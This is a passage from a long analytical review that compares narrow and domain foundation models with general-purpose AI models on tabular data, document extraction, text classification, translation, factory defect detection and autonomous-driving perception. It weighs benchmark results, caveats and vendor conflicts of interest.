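|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53–58 million |
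| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

Jäger and colleagues report that TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on a reduced version of BeyondArena with fewer splits. Tuned ensembles of conventional networks still scored highest on grouped, temporal and large data, but by a smaller margin than before. When large tables were excluded, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these ensembles on grouped and temporal data. Some of the improvement came from also giving the network each value's rank within its column. This gives it a strength of tree models, because taking the logarithm of a column changes neither the ranks nor the ways a tree can split the rows.

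A bank that handles a million card payments a day would reach the million-row limit in one day, although it could stay under it by keeping every fraudulent payment and only a sample of legitimate ones. Above 128,000 rows, computing time grows with the square of the number of rows. To compensate, the model can process the labelled rows once, cache the results, and then score a new row in well under a second. The bank would have to rebuild the cache to include newer payments. Whether it could afford to score every payment this way depends on the cost per prediction.

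The result on grouped data also depends on a choice Prior Labs made. BeyondArena normally removes the column that identifies the group. Jäger and colleagues argue that this is unfair to foundation models, because tuned models can still learn about the groups when engineers check them on held-out groups during tuning. They therefore gave the column back to the TabPFN models on some of the grouped tasks, which moved TabPFN-3.5 from sixth place to first on grouped data without large tables. Their argument is reasonable, and a real user could do the same. However, they tried several ways of encoding the column and kept the best for each model, and they tested only the default versions of trees and conventional networks.

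*Beyond IID* has ten authors, four of whom, including Purucker and Erickson, are affiliated with Prior Labs, which has an obvious interest in the results. Others on the team co-wrote the competing models TabICLv2 and RealMLP. The code and data are public, the team published results that were awkward for its own models, and rival companies have since overtaken TabPFN-3.5 on TabArena. Crude favouritism is therefore unlikely, but there could still be subtler influences, such as on which tasks seem worth including.

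Most later evidence also comes from developers. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) claims first place on eight benchmarks, including TabArena and BeyondArena, for a model that can take in 150 million cells, such as a million rows of 150 columns. LimiX-2-1016 ranked above Kumo-Tabular on TabArena in the November standings, so the lead can change within weeks. On BeyondArena's random-split datasets, Kumo-Tabular led and Seldon was second. Neuralk reports those datasets separately because its models don't represent time or groups.

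*FTFM* (2026) is useful because it includes results unfavorable to its own model. FTFM ranked first of 29 methods on BeyondArena's smaller classification tables, but on 20 tables of 10,000 to 100,000 rows it scored 1168, behind tuned ensembles of CatBoost (1180) and RealMLP (1201). RealMLP tied with TabPFN-3, the best foundation model in that comparison. Trees and conventional networks were evidently still competitive on these medium tables, even though TabPFN-3.5 has a larger lead on TabArena's medium tables than on its small ones.

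The blog post *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* is an outside analysis of another Neuralk benchmark, in which foundation models won about 83% of 189 classification tasks. According to the post's rules of thumb, foundation models do best on tables with fewer than 44,000 rows and few categorical columns. Boosted trees do better on smallish tables with many categorical columns and on larger tables with a yes-or-no outcome, while tuned networks suit large tables with many classes or very unequal ones. Card fraud data are large, with many categorical columns and extremely unequal classes, so the rules favor trees or tuned networks. However, the rules cover models that predate TabPFN-3.5, and the post's writer adds that the advice in December 2025 would have been to use foundation models only on very small datasets.

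Columns with many categories may remain difficult for foundation models. In one of Neuralk's artificial tests, a column had 1,000 possible values, as a column of merchants might. The best possible accuracy was 81.0%, and no foundation model got above 74.5%. *Seldon TFM family* gives no score for trees on this test, so trees might have done no better.

There seems to be no public comparison on business tables by a large bank or an auditor with no model of its own. Such a comparison would be more useful than another leaderboard from a vendor.

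### What a benchmark win leaves out

Erickson and colleagues tested the models without adding new columns to the tables, and acknowledge that doing so could change the ranking. Much of a fraud team's effort goes into creating such columns. For example, somebody has to work out that the number of payments on a card in the past hour is informative, then build software that computes it in time. Good columns help both kinds of model, and they might close most of a 10% gap in error.

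The choice of datasets can also hide cases where there is little reason to switch. Neuralk's suite of 54 business tasks excludes any dataset on which boosted trees already scored close to the maximum. Leaving them out makes sense for telling strong models apart, but a company with such a dataset has very little to gain from a new model.

Licences limit the use of some of these models in production. Anyone may test TabPFN-3.5 on their own data, but the licence for the public weights forbids production use, including using the outputs in a company's internal commercial decisions. A firm must buy a commercial licence for that. Neuralk allows internal business use of its small model but not of the larger Seldon, which has better results. NVIDIA released Kumo Tabular under an open licence, so licensing may become less of an obstacle. The main tree libraries are free for commercial use.

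If a lender that must give reasons for refusing loans switched from trees to a foundation model, it would have to explain predictions that depend on thousands of other customers' records. Both kinds of model have methods for estimating how much each column contributed to a prediction, but the lender would have to validate them again for the new model. It would also need new monitoring, staff who know what to do when the system fails, and probably new hardware. Erickson and colleagues think practitioners mostly stay with trees because deep learning software has been worse written and maintained. If they are right, trees persist partly because of inertia that better software could overcome.

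One compromise, proposed in *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026), is to distill tabular foundation models into gradient-boosted trees that run on ordinary processors.

Evidence of production use is thin. Jäger and colleagues mention hundreds of published applications and millions of downloads, and the models are available through Amazon, Microsoft and SAP. This shows wide interest, but some downloads may be for coursework, and the licence bars production use by anyone who only downloads the weights. The report names no company that has replaced a tree model with TabPFN. The 2025 survey of practitioners found tree libraries still in wide use, but most of the models that now lead TabArena came out after it, so it can't show how widely they are used in production.

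### Whether switching would be absorption

Suppose a bank replaced thirty tree models with one tabular foundation model, giving it a set of labelled rows for each task. The bank would no longer train a model for each task, which would count against the version of Drexler's picture in which developers build every service from scratch. But the new model would still only fill in a column, with no more autonomy than the trees had. Because it is a domain foundation model, the switch would be adaptation to a domain rather than absorption by a general-purpose model.

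The benchmarks offer little evidence about absorption by general-purpose language models, because such models are rarely entered in them. None of the 27 TabArena entries that Jäger and colleagues list is one. They may be absent because they are bad at the task, or because few people have thought it worth paying for one to read 100,000 rows of numbers.

In BeyondArena, Purucker and colleagues use a language-model encoder with about eight billion parameters to turn each text column into an embedding of 32 numbers, which they give to whichever model makes the prediction. This usually worked better on short texts than a traditional method that counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. The traditional method usually worked better on texts averaging more than 50 characters, perhaps because 32 numbers are too few to represent a long text.

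## Tests on text and document processing

Test results only partly support the expectation that general-purpose models will take over text tasks early. Single models that read a whole page are displacing older systems that chain several components together, but the most accurate of these single models are mostly small and trained only to read documents. In text classification, small models trained on enough labelled examples still match or beat much larger prompted models on most tests.

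### How software reads an invoice

Suppose a company receives a scanned invoice and needs the supplier's name, the date, the account number and the total. In an older pipeline, character recognition first turns the image into letters and digits, each with a position on the page. Layout analysis groups these into blocks, such as an address, a table of goods and a box of totals. A field extractor, often a small classifier trained on labelled invoices, then identifies which number is the total. Finally, hand-written rules check the result, for instance by adding up the line items and comparing the sum with the total.

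Any of these stages can go wrong. The character recogniser may read a zero as the letter O, layout analysis may merge two columns, and the extractor may pick the subtotal instead of the total. The extractor typically receives only text and positions, so it can't return to the image to correct a misread digit. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) describes such chains as fragile for this reason. If the first three stages were each right 97% of the time, independently, the chain would be right about 91% of the time (0.97³). The rules would flag some of the errors, but a person would usually have to fix them.

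A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can replace the first three stages. The company gives it the page and a list of fields, and it writes out the values. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025) found that general models extracted invoice fields more accurately from the image than from a text version of it. The models still confused zeros with letters in account numbers, where the surrounding words don't show which character is correct.

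Vision-language models also make errors that are rare in the older pipeline, such as skipping a paragraph or writing a plausible value that isn't on the page. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) attributes these errors to lost visual detail, partial coverage of complicated layouts, and mistakes that build up over a long output. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test on bank cheques, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to return every date-like string, which produced 686 wrong dates and 304 right ones. A better prompt might fix that. Some very small models in the same test repeated one number until they reached their output limit.

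*From Recognition to Reasoning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 10,656 receipts and invoices with 19 fields to extract. The paper's fine-tuned four-billion-parameter model mostly failed by leaving fields out, while Gemini-3-Pro more often invented values, sometimes ones that made the sums agree. For an accountant, an invented value that makes the sums agree is worse than a missing one, because it passes the check that should have caught it.

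The older design is still useful where invoice layouts rarely change. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) found that an extractor based on a language model was more accurate than Docling, an open-source pipeline, but that Docling was cheaper. A company with hundreds of suppliers would probably care more about accuracy on unfamiliar layouts than a company with three.

### Classification and extraction

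An encoder is a language model that turns text into embeddings instead of generating text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best known, and ModernBERT is a recent one. Engineers make an encoder into a classifier by adding a small output layer and fine-tuning the model on labelled texts.

Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared three fine-tuned encoders from the BERT family with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received instructions and, in some runs, a few labelled examples. The comparison uses F1, which equals 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Precision, *P*, is the share of the texts a model puts in a category that belong there, and recall, *R*, is the share of the category's texts that the model finds. The scores below are F1 averaged over the categories, and the costs are approximate.

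| Dataset | Labelled training texts | Best encoder: F1, cost per million texts | Best prompted model: F1, cost per million texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB: film reviews, 2 categories | 25,000 | RoBERTa: 94.8%, $33 | Claude: 96.5%, $2,120 |
| SST-2: phrases about films, 2 categories | 47,144 | BERT: 94.4%, $8 | Claude: 94.4%, $600 |
| AG News: news topics, 4 categories | 120,000 | RoBERTa: 94.6%, $10 | Claude: 91.4%, $440 |
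| DBPedia: encyclopaedia entries, 14 categories | 560,000 | DistilBERT: 99.4%, $7 | Claude: 98.8%, $750 |

IMDB was the only dataset on which Claude clearly won. It did nearly as well on IMDB without examples, at a cost of about $1,175 per million reviews. The encoder costs exclude labelling and training and are based on a steadily busy server, so how much an encoder saves depends on volume.

Both prompted models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones might score higher. But I don't expect them to close the whole gap on AG News, because some of it probably comes from the dataset's own conventions. For example, a report on a software company's profits could count as business or technology. An encoder can learn from 120,000 examples which label the dataset's makers preferred, while a more capable model with a short prompt would still have to guess.

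*Trained Miniatures* (2025) cites a 2024 evaluation in which smaller fine-tuned models beat prompted large ones across 16 classification datasets, so the encoders' advantage has lasted through at least one change of large models.

Small encoders do much worse without labelled examples of the task. *BTZSC* (2026) tests models on 22 classification datasets without task-specific training, and several models built on ModernBERT averaged between 58% and 65% accuracy. A company with a new set of categories and no labelled texts would usually do better to start by prompting a language model.

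Extraction accuracy also depends on the dataset. GLiNER is a family of small encoders that take a text and a list of entity types, such as "drug" or "city", and mark the matching words. It produces only one kind of output but accepts types from any field, so it is hard to call either narrow or general. Without further training, the versions in *The Million-Label NER* (2026) scored 77–80% F1 on a dataset drawn from Wikipedia but 11–15% on HarveyNER. In *GLiNER-BioMed* (2025), a biomedical version outperformed the large models that had labelled its training data, but its F1 was still only about 60%.

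These results favour a small model when the categories are stable, thousands of labelled examples exist, and there is enough text to justify the work of training. A bank that sorts complaints into the same twelve categories every day fits that description. If it added a category each month, it could edit a prompt in minutes but would need new labelled examples each time to retrain an encoder.

### Document-reading benchmarks

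OmniDocBench tests whether a model can turn a page into structured text. Version 1.6 has 1,651 pages, and the overall score is the average of three scores out of 100, for text, formulas and tables. The text score falls as the edit distance rises. Edit distance is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to reach the correct text, relative to its length. PureDocBench uses a similar score but presents the same pages in several conditions, including clean copies and copies recaptured with a camera.

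*Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), a report on a model from Tencent, collects results from both public leaderboards:

| Model | Trained for | Parameters | OmniDocBench v1.6 | PureDocBench, clean | PureDocBench, recaptured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youtu-Parsing-Omni | Transcribing documents, images, audio and video | 5 billion | 96.96 | 82.61 | 68.13 |
| TeleOCR | Documents | 1.2 billion | 96.91 | 86.90 | 70.85 |
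| OvisOCR2 | Documents | 0.8 billion | 96.47 | 81.55 | 66.56 |
| GLM-OCR | Documents | 0.9 billion | 95.22 | 68.65 | 58.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (OmniDocBench), 3.1 Pro (PureDocBench) | General use | Undisclosed | 92.91 | 70.04 | 71.98 |
| GPT-5.2 (OmniDocBench), GPT-5.6 (PureDocBench) | General use | Undisclosed | 86.59 | 74.15 | 61.59 |

Small document models clearly lead on OmniDocBench. Even OpenDoc-0.1B, with 100 million parameters, scored 90.67, higher than GPT-5.2. Tables account for nearly two-thirds of TeleOCR's lead over Gemini, while the two are almost level on formulas. *FinixDoc* (2026), which presents a model for financial documents, reports the same order on an earlier version of the benchmark, although its own model scored below competing document-only models.

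The narrow models' lead may be smaller in practice than it looks. The general models in the OmniDocBench comparison are several releases old, and the pages have become easy for the best systems. On Wild-OmniDocBench, a harder variant, GLM-OCR scored only 85.08, according to the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026). On PureDocBench, TeleOCR scored 16 points lower on recaptured pages than on clean ones, while Gemini's score did not drop and was slightly higher than TeleOCR's on the recaptured pages. A company whose staff photograph receipts with their phones might reasonably choose Gemini, even though TeleOCR is much better on clean pages.

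The best general models also beat document-only models on difficult material. *Dr. DocBench* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 4,514 book pages with content such as chemical diagrams, sheet music and dense reference tables. GPT-5.5 led with 61.9 out of 100. MinerU 2.5, the better of the two document-only models, scored 54.4, although it had the best table score of all. Yang and colleagues had picked books on which three of the models disagreed: Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two document-only models, MinerU and PaddleOCR-VL. This probably lowered the scores of all three, but it can't easily explain the whole gap between MinerU and GPT-5.5, since Gemini still came within two points of GPT-5.5.

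Another benchmark, olmOCR-bench, replaces edit distance with 7,010 pass-or-fail tests on 1,403 pages. A test might check that one sentence comes before another. *olmOCR 2* (2025) explains that a caption can correctly appear before or after the main text, but edit distance would penalise one of the two orders. The latest comparison, in *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026), puts the team's own model 0.3 points ahead of the next best. Such a small lead means little, especially as an audit in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for French PDF-to-Markdown Conversion* (2026) traced some failures to mistakes in the benchmark's reference answers. All nine systems in the comparison are built for documents, so the ranking doesn't show how general models would do.

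The new document readers are narrow, but they draw heavily on general models. OCRia-1 began as Qwen3.5-4B, a general vision-language model, and its developers adapted it to document reading by fine-tuning it on about 101,000 pages, most of them transcribed by larger models. Some of the old division into stages also survives. PaddleOCR-VL and MinerU2.5 still analyse the layout first and then read each region separately, which keeps each output short and preserves detail.

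A document reader can also handle many tasks without losing accuracy, so each task doesn't need its own model. Youtu-Parsing-Omni handles ten transcription tasks, including sheet music. Its character error rate on sheet music was 22.7%, compared with 23.3% for a dedicated music model and 45.0% for GPT-5.6. The gap with GPT-5.6 suggests that training for transcription still helps a great deal.

### Machine translation

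Older translation services run networks that, like the Google system that impressed Drexler, were trained only on matching sentences in different languages. Language models have since become serious rivals. WMT, a yearly conference that compares translation systems, titled its 2023 findings "LLMs are here but not quite there yet". The 2024 title was "The LLM era is here but MT [machine translation] is not solved yet", and the 2025 title was "Time to stop evaluating on easy test sets", according to the references in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026).

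Titles are weak evidence, and rankings also need to be read with caution. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic scores might favour systems that generate several translations and use a similar score to pick one. They planned to replace the ranking with one based on human judgements. A team may also have fine-tuned its language model only for translation, which would make it a new narrow model, like the document readers.

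Contest results also don't show which systems translation companies use. No large service seems to have published quality and cost measurements from before and after switching to a general model. It is plausible that general models are absorbing the work of specialized translation systems, but this is poorly documented.

### Moves in production

The best-documented move was from a general model to a small one. Preply, a company that connects language learners with tutors, wanted to track which points of grammar each learner had mastered. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) describes a pilot in which GPT-5.4 read sentences from lesson transcripts and marked correct and incorrect uses of 34 grammar concepts. Each request included a 3,810-token prompt. The annotations were good enough, but a full launch would have cost too much, so Preply offered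 the feature to only a small fraction of learners.

The team then fine-tuned a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters on about 187,000 examples and cut the prompt to 375 tokens. Serving costs fell by a factor of about 16. On 689 human-labelled sentences representative of daily traffic, the results were:

| Model | Concept only: precision, recall | Concept, exact words and verdict: precision, recall |
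|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 82.3%, 76.4% | 67.8%, 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 87.7%, 89.7% | 74.4%, 76.0% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, fine-tuned | 91.7%, 94.4% | 82.7%, 85.2% |

The small model's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol roughly doubles on the stricter test, which also requires a model to identify the exact words and judge correctly whether the learner used them properly. Part of this lead probably comes from learning Preply's conventions, such as where a marked phrase should begin. The model learned these from carefully prepared data. When the team trained the same model on GPT-5.4's unreviewed annotations instead, its recall on the stricter test was only 44.5%.

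Celikik and colleagues work for Preply and can't release the data, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Engagement rose by 15.8% in their 35-day live experiment, but the experiment tested the whole feature, so it doesn't show that learners preferred the small model to GPT-5.4. Another language model still writes the corrected sentence that the small model receives. A planned version with more than 300 concepts should show how well the approach handles a changing set of labels.

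Two other cases include measurements but no completed switch. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) replayed recorded production decisions through a fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters. The smaller model cost $0.19–0.38 per thousand decisions on a fully used processor, compared with $1.90–7.70 for the large model used to train it. A version half the size was slightly faster but produced too many malformed answers to use. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) describes a system for extracting merchant names from payment records that already ran on a fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters. Its developers tested 14 smaller versions on 1,213 records using production-style servers, and the accuracy rankings from their earlier tests largely held.

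The claim that document pipelines are disappearing has weaker support. Rangapur and colleagues write that models with one to four billion parameters have replaced these pipelines in most open systems, but they give no count and no before-and-after error rates. They work for LlamaIndex, which sells document parsing, and three of them helped create ParseBench, the benchmark on which their model has its largest lead. Still, the claim fits two well-known open projects, MinerU and PaddleOCR. *ParseBench* (2026) lists both among the open-source pipelines, and both now offer vision-language models with about a billion parameters.

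## Tests on factory inspection and machine perception

General models are much further behind on factory images than on invoices. On a public collection of specialist images, the best model working from text alone scored less than a third as high as small detectors trained on each dataset. But some of the best small detectors now start from a general image model, so a model used only for inspection can still have learned from other kinds of images.

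### Detection and anomaly detection

Suppose a company moulds plastic bottle caps and wants a camera to pick out the bad ones. A detector would find kinds of defects the company already knows about, such as cracks. It learns from pictures in which someone has drawn a box around each crack, and it draws similar boxes on new pictures. An anomaly detector learns only from pictures of good caps and flags anything unusual, so it could catch a dead fly in a cap even if the company hadn't anticipated that defect.

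In *From Benchmarks to Reality*, Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) point out that engineers can hardly foresee every defect before production starts. Pictures of good products are also easier to collect and need no labelling. The anomaly detector still has to show where the fault is, so that staff can trust the rejection and look for the cause.

To build the crack detector, engineers choose a camera and lamps that make cracks visible, perhaps lighting the caps from one side so that a crack casts a shadow. Inspectors label some pictures, and the engineers fine-tune a model on them. The model also has to keep up with the cycle time, the time between one product and the next. At 600 caps a minute, a new picture arrives every 100 milliseconds, and the model must classify each cap before it passes the air jet that removes bad ones.

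The engineers then set a threshold for rejecting caps. If the model gives a probability *p* of a crack, a missed crack costs *M*, and scrapping a good cap costs *S*, rejection is cheaper on average when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*S*, or *p* > *S*/(*S* + *M*). If a leaking bottle costs €20 and a cap costs two cents, the factory should reject any cap with more than about a 0.1% chance of a crack. For an expensive engine part, it would probably have a person check doubtful cases instead.

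### General vision models

An engineer could get some of this from a model that someone else has trained. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model from Meta that takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", or a box around one example, and outlines every matching object. Its training data covered four million different phrases. The model processes a picture with more than 100 objects in 30 milliseconds when run on an H200, an expensive data-centre processor.

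Meta's SAM 3 can outline and track almost any kind of object but does nothing else, which makes it a domain foundation model for images. It scored 54.1 on Meta's own benchmark, compared with 13.0 for the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash and an estimated 72.8 for people.

DINOv3 turns each small square of an image into an embedding, and engineers can add a small output layer that learns which embeddings indicate a crack. The paper *DINOv3* (2025) tests the embeddings in much this way, keeping the large network frozen and adding only lightweight components on top.

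Vision-language models such as Gemini can also detect objects, by writing the coordinates of boxes around them. GroundingDINO, which is unrelated to DINOv3, is a much smaller model that finds objects matching a text description.

### Roboflow100-VL

*Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on 100 specialist datasets, with 164,149 images and 564 kinds of object in total. The datasets come from a public website run by Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools. They include X-rays, aerial photographs and images of industrial parts.

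The score is mean average precision, or mAP. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, exceeds a threshold. mAP averages precision over levels of recall, thresholds from 50% to 95%, and kinds of object. A perfect detector would score 100. YOLO, in the table below, is a family of small, fast detectors.

| Model | Examples from the dataset | mAP, industrial datasets | mAP, all 100 |
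|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | None | 10.3 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per kind of object, in the prompt | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| YOLOv8 small, fine-tuned | 10 per kind of object | 28.1 | 20.7 |
| GroundingDINO, fine-tuned | 10 per kind of object | 37.5 | 33.3 |
| YOLOv11 medium, fine-tuned | Full training set | – | 56.5 |

SAM 3 shows a similar pattern. Carion and colleagues report 15.2 without examples and 36.5 after fine-tuning on ten examples per kind of object.

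The scores without examples probably make general models look worse than they would on an average job, because Robicheaux and colleagues removed datasets with common objects. On ODinW-13, an easier collection from the same website, GroundingDINO scored 49.2. The scoring also puts Gemini at a disadvantage, because mAP ranks boxes by confidence and Gemini doesn't give a confidence for each box. Robicheaux and colleagues report two different averages for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same kind of prompt, 13.3 and 5.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro is several releases old, and newer models may do better, but they would have to score far higher to match a detector trained on the full data.

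A few examples can close much of the gap. In a competition on 20 of the datasets, with ten examples per kind of object, the winning team scored 50.1 overall and 62.3 on industrial images, while fine-tuned GroundingDINO scored 33.3 overall and 37.8 on industrial images. A general detector could therefore be most useful in the first weeks of a new product, when the factory has seen only a few examples of each defect.

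### Why unfamiliar images are hard

Web photographs mostly show common things in ordinary light, including many cars but few X-rays, thermal images or close-ups of weld seams. GroundingDINO's average on the medical datasets was 2.1.

The object names in these tests are often as unfamiliar to models as the images. Roboflow100-VL includes acronyms, scientific names and labels that depend on context, such as a "block" in volleyball. In a moulding plant, "flash" means a thin edge of surplus plastic, but a model trained on web captions may interpret it as a bright light.

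Gemini's score fell from 13.3 to 6.1 when written instructions replaced the names of the objects, even though explaining the terms should help. Robicheaux and colleagues suspect that developers had trained these models for detection with rigid prompts, and so they can't use the extra text. If so, better training could fix the problem.

A company's conventions matter here too, as they did for Preply's grammar annotations. The cap maker might accept a scratch on the inside of a cap but reject the same scratch on the outside.

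### A general backbone in a small detector

Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025), in *RF-DETR*, built a fast detector with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, as its backbone, the main part of a vision network, which turns the picture into features. They fine-tuned the whole detector on the target images. At each training step, the program randomly picked the image resolution, the number of layers in the final stage and a few other settings. All combinations of these settings share one set of parameters. Engineers can therefore test thousands of combinations afterwards and choose the most accurate one that is fast enough for their line, without training again.

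The table gives results on Roboflow100-VL after training on the full datasets, with times measured on an NVIDIA T4, a modest processor by current standards.

| Model | Parameters | mAP | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 medium | 20 million | 57.0 | 5.1 |
| D-FINE medium | 19 million | 60.6 | 5.6 |
| RF-DETR medium | 34 million | 61.7 | 4.6 |
| RF-DETR 2x-large | 124 million | 63.3 | 15.6 |
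| GroundingDINO tiny | 173 million | 62.3 | 309.9 |

RF-DETR would easily keep up with the bottle caps, but GroundingDINO would take three times as long as the time available. Part of that gap is due to the slower software GroundingDINO ran on. Replacing an earlier backbone with DINOv2 added two points on COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs. But D-FINE, a small detector without a DINO backbone, is only about a point behind RF-DETR on the specialist images. A general backbone seems to help modestly when a factory has plenty of labels. Robinson and colleagues found that it helped more on small datasets.

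Robinson and the four other developers of RF-DETR all worked on Roboflow100-VL too. They give YOLOv11 medium a score of 48.3 on COCO, while its own developers report 51.5. Robinson and colleagues measured speed and accuracy on the same compressed version of each model, which is reasonable because a factory would run that version. RF-DETR medium scored 54.7, which is higher than either figure for YOLOv11 medium.

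Replacing YOLO with RF-DETR would be adaptation to a domain, like a bank's switch from tree models to a tabular foundation model. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) describes a similar design for finding edited areas in photographs. One version keeps DINOv3 frozen and trains only small added matrices and a light output layer.

### Anomaly detection on MVTec AD 2

A general backbone may not need fine-tuning for anomaly detection, but MVTec AD, the usual benchmark, has become too easy to test this. The method in *NFAD* (2026) perfectly separates good and defective images in eight of MVTec AD's fifteen product categories. To address this problem, Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) had already introduced eight harder scenarios in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, with more than 8,000 images of products such as glass vials, loose rice and sheet metal.

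In *SuperADD*, Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) use DINOv3 exactly as its developers released it. They run it on pictures of good products and store a varied selection of the resulting embeddings in a memory bank. The anomaly score for each small square *x* of a new picture is the distance from its embedding *f*(*x*) to the nearest embedding *m* in the bank, min |*f*(*x*) − *m*|. The program averages this distance over four layers of the network.

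The program sets the threshold by scoring some pictures of good items that it has set aside, finding the value that 95% of the scores fall below, and multiplying that value by about 1.3 to 1.5. A factory that changed its product would need new pictures of good items but no training run.

The scores below are F1 scores, computed over the pixels each method marks as defective. Mixed lighting includes conditions missing from the training pictures.

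| Method | Approach | F1, regular lighting | F1, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperADD, 2026 | Memory bank, DINOv3 | 57.4% | 54.4% |
| ISVL, winner of a 2025 contest | Trained on good products | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperAD, 2025 | Memory bank, DINOv2 | 47.8% | 43.2% |
| EfficientAD | Trained on good products | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| PatchCore | Memory bank, older network | 3.7% | 3.4% |

PatchCore works on the same principle as SuperADD, so the memory bank alone can't explain the difference. DINOv3 probably accounts for some of it, but Roming and colleagues also changed how the program divides the images, chooses which embeddings to store and post-processes the result. The threshold also matters a great deal, because a poor one can give a low F1 score to a model whose underlying scores are good.

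SuperADD's scores also vary widely by product, from 88.5% on fabric to 11.6% on cans, and 0.4% on cans in mixed lighting. The trained ISVL scored 14 points higher on sheet metal. SuperADD often misses thin scratches and absent parts, such as the broken-off end of a wall plug. When a part is absent, the remaining surface can look normal, so comparing small squares of the image doesn't help much. A vision-language model that can recognize a whole wall plug might do better. Heckler-Kram and colleagues ran a separate contest for such models on faults like swapped components.

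Factory lighting changes as lamps age and sunlight gets in, and a factory may then start throwing away good products. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) examines the trained method that ISVL is largely based on. Under one change of lighting, a version of this method lost 1.7 points on telling pictures of defective products from pictures of good ones, but 9.3 points on locating the defects.

Other benchmarks cover a wider range of products. *Real-IAD* (2024) has 150,000 images of 30 objects from several angles, and *Omni-AD* covers 150 products from 16 industries and includes tasks for multimodal language models. *Kaputt* (2025) covers more than 48,000 different objects in retail warehouses rather than factories. None of the leading methods tested on it exceeded 56.96% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The method in *NFAD* averaged 91.5% on Real-IAD on the same kind of measure.

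Inspection models can be narrow partly because engineers have already removed most of the variation from the scene. The cap maker's camera photographs the same type of cap from the same angle all day, while warehouse items arrive in many shapes and positions.

### Private factory data

Most pictures from production lines never become public, so benchmarks leave out much of what would matter to the cap maker. The largest omission may be how rare defects are. About one in eight images in *Kaputt* shows a defective item. At that rate, if a model catches 95% of defects and wrongly flags 1% of good items, about 93% of its alarms will be correct. On a line where one cap in a thousand is bad, only about 9% of the same model's alarms will be correct.

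Efficiency is a stated aim of the contest that SuperADD entered, but the ranking uses only F1, which does not measure speed. SuperADD's backbone has about 840 million parameters and processes each picture as several overlapping tiles, so it may need better hardware than a factory has beside the line. Heckler-Kram and colleagues concluded from the 2025 contest that methods would have to become more efficient to meet on-site limits on time and computing power.

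Private data could favour either side, as it could with stable and changing categories of text. A factory that has made the same cap for ten years may have thousands of labelled cracks, while one that changes products every month may have almost none.

### Perception in Waymo's cars

*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, describes a perception system already in service. It says developers of self-driving cars used to build separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights. Waymo says this approach became impossible to maintain at scale, and that it has moved to fewer, larger "specialized foundation models".

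Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three parts of its main model. The first combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) so the car can react quickly. The second is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data. It can signal that the car should turn around if a vehicle is burning ahead, even when the lane is clear. The third uses the output of the other two to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path.

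The full-size driving model is too big to run in the car in real time, so Waymo distils it into a smaller model with a similar structure. The smaller model drives, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo says vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and, on their own, too weak at spatial reasoning.

These are Waymo's own claims, and it gives no model sizes, response times or comparisons with the old modules. It also has a commercial reason to stress how hard self-driving is. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai says safe deployment takes more than better AI, while some competitors rely increasingly on a single end-to-end system.

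If Waymo's account is accurate, larger models now do the work of many narrow ones, but the larger models are built for driving. Gemini helped train one component and did not replace the whole system. The move is also evidence against the from-scratch reading of Drexler's report. Specialising in driving did not limit the system's freedom to act, since it steers a car through traffic without a human driver.

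## Tests of forecasting and scientific models

On public forecasting benchmarks, a single pretrained model now usually beats models that engineers tuned separately for each dataset. Learned models have made similar gains in weather forecasting and protein science. The winning models in all three fields are still narrow in that each produces only one kind of output.

### Demand forecasting before pretrained models

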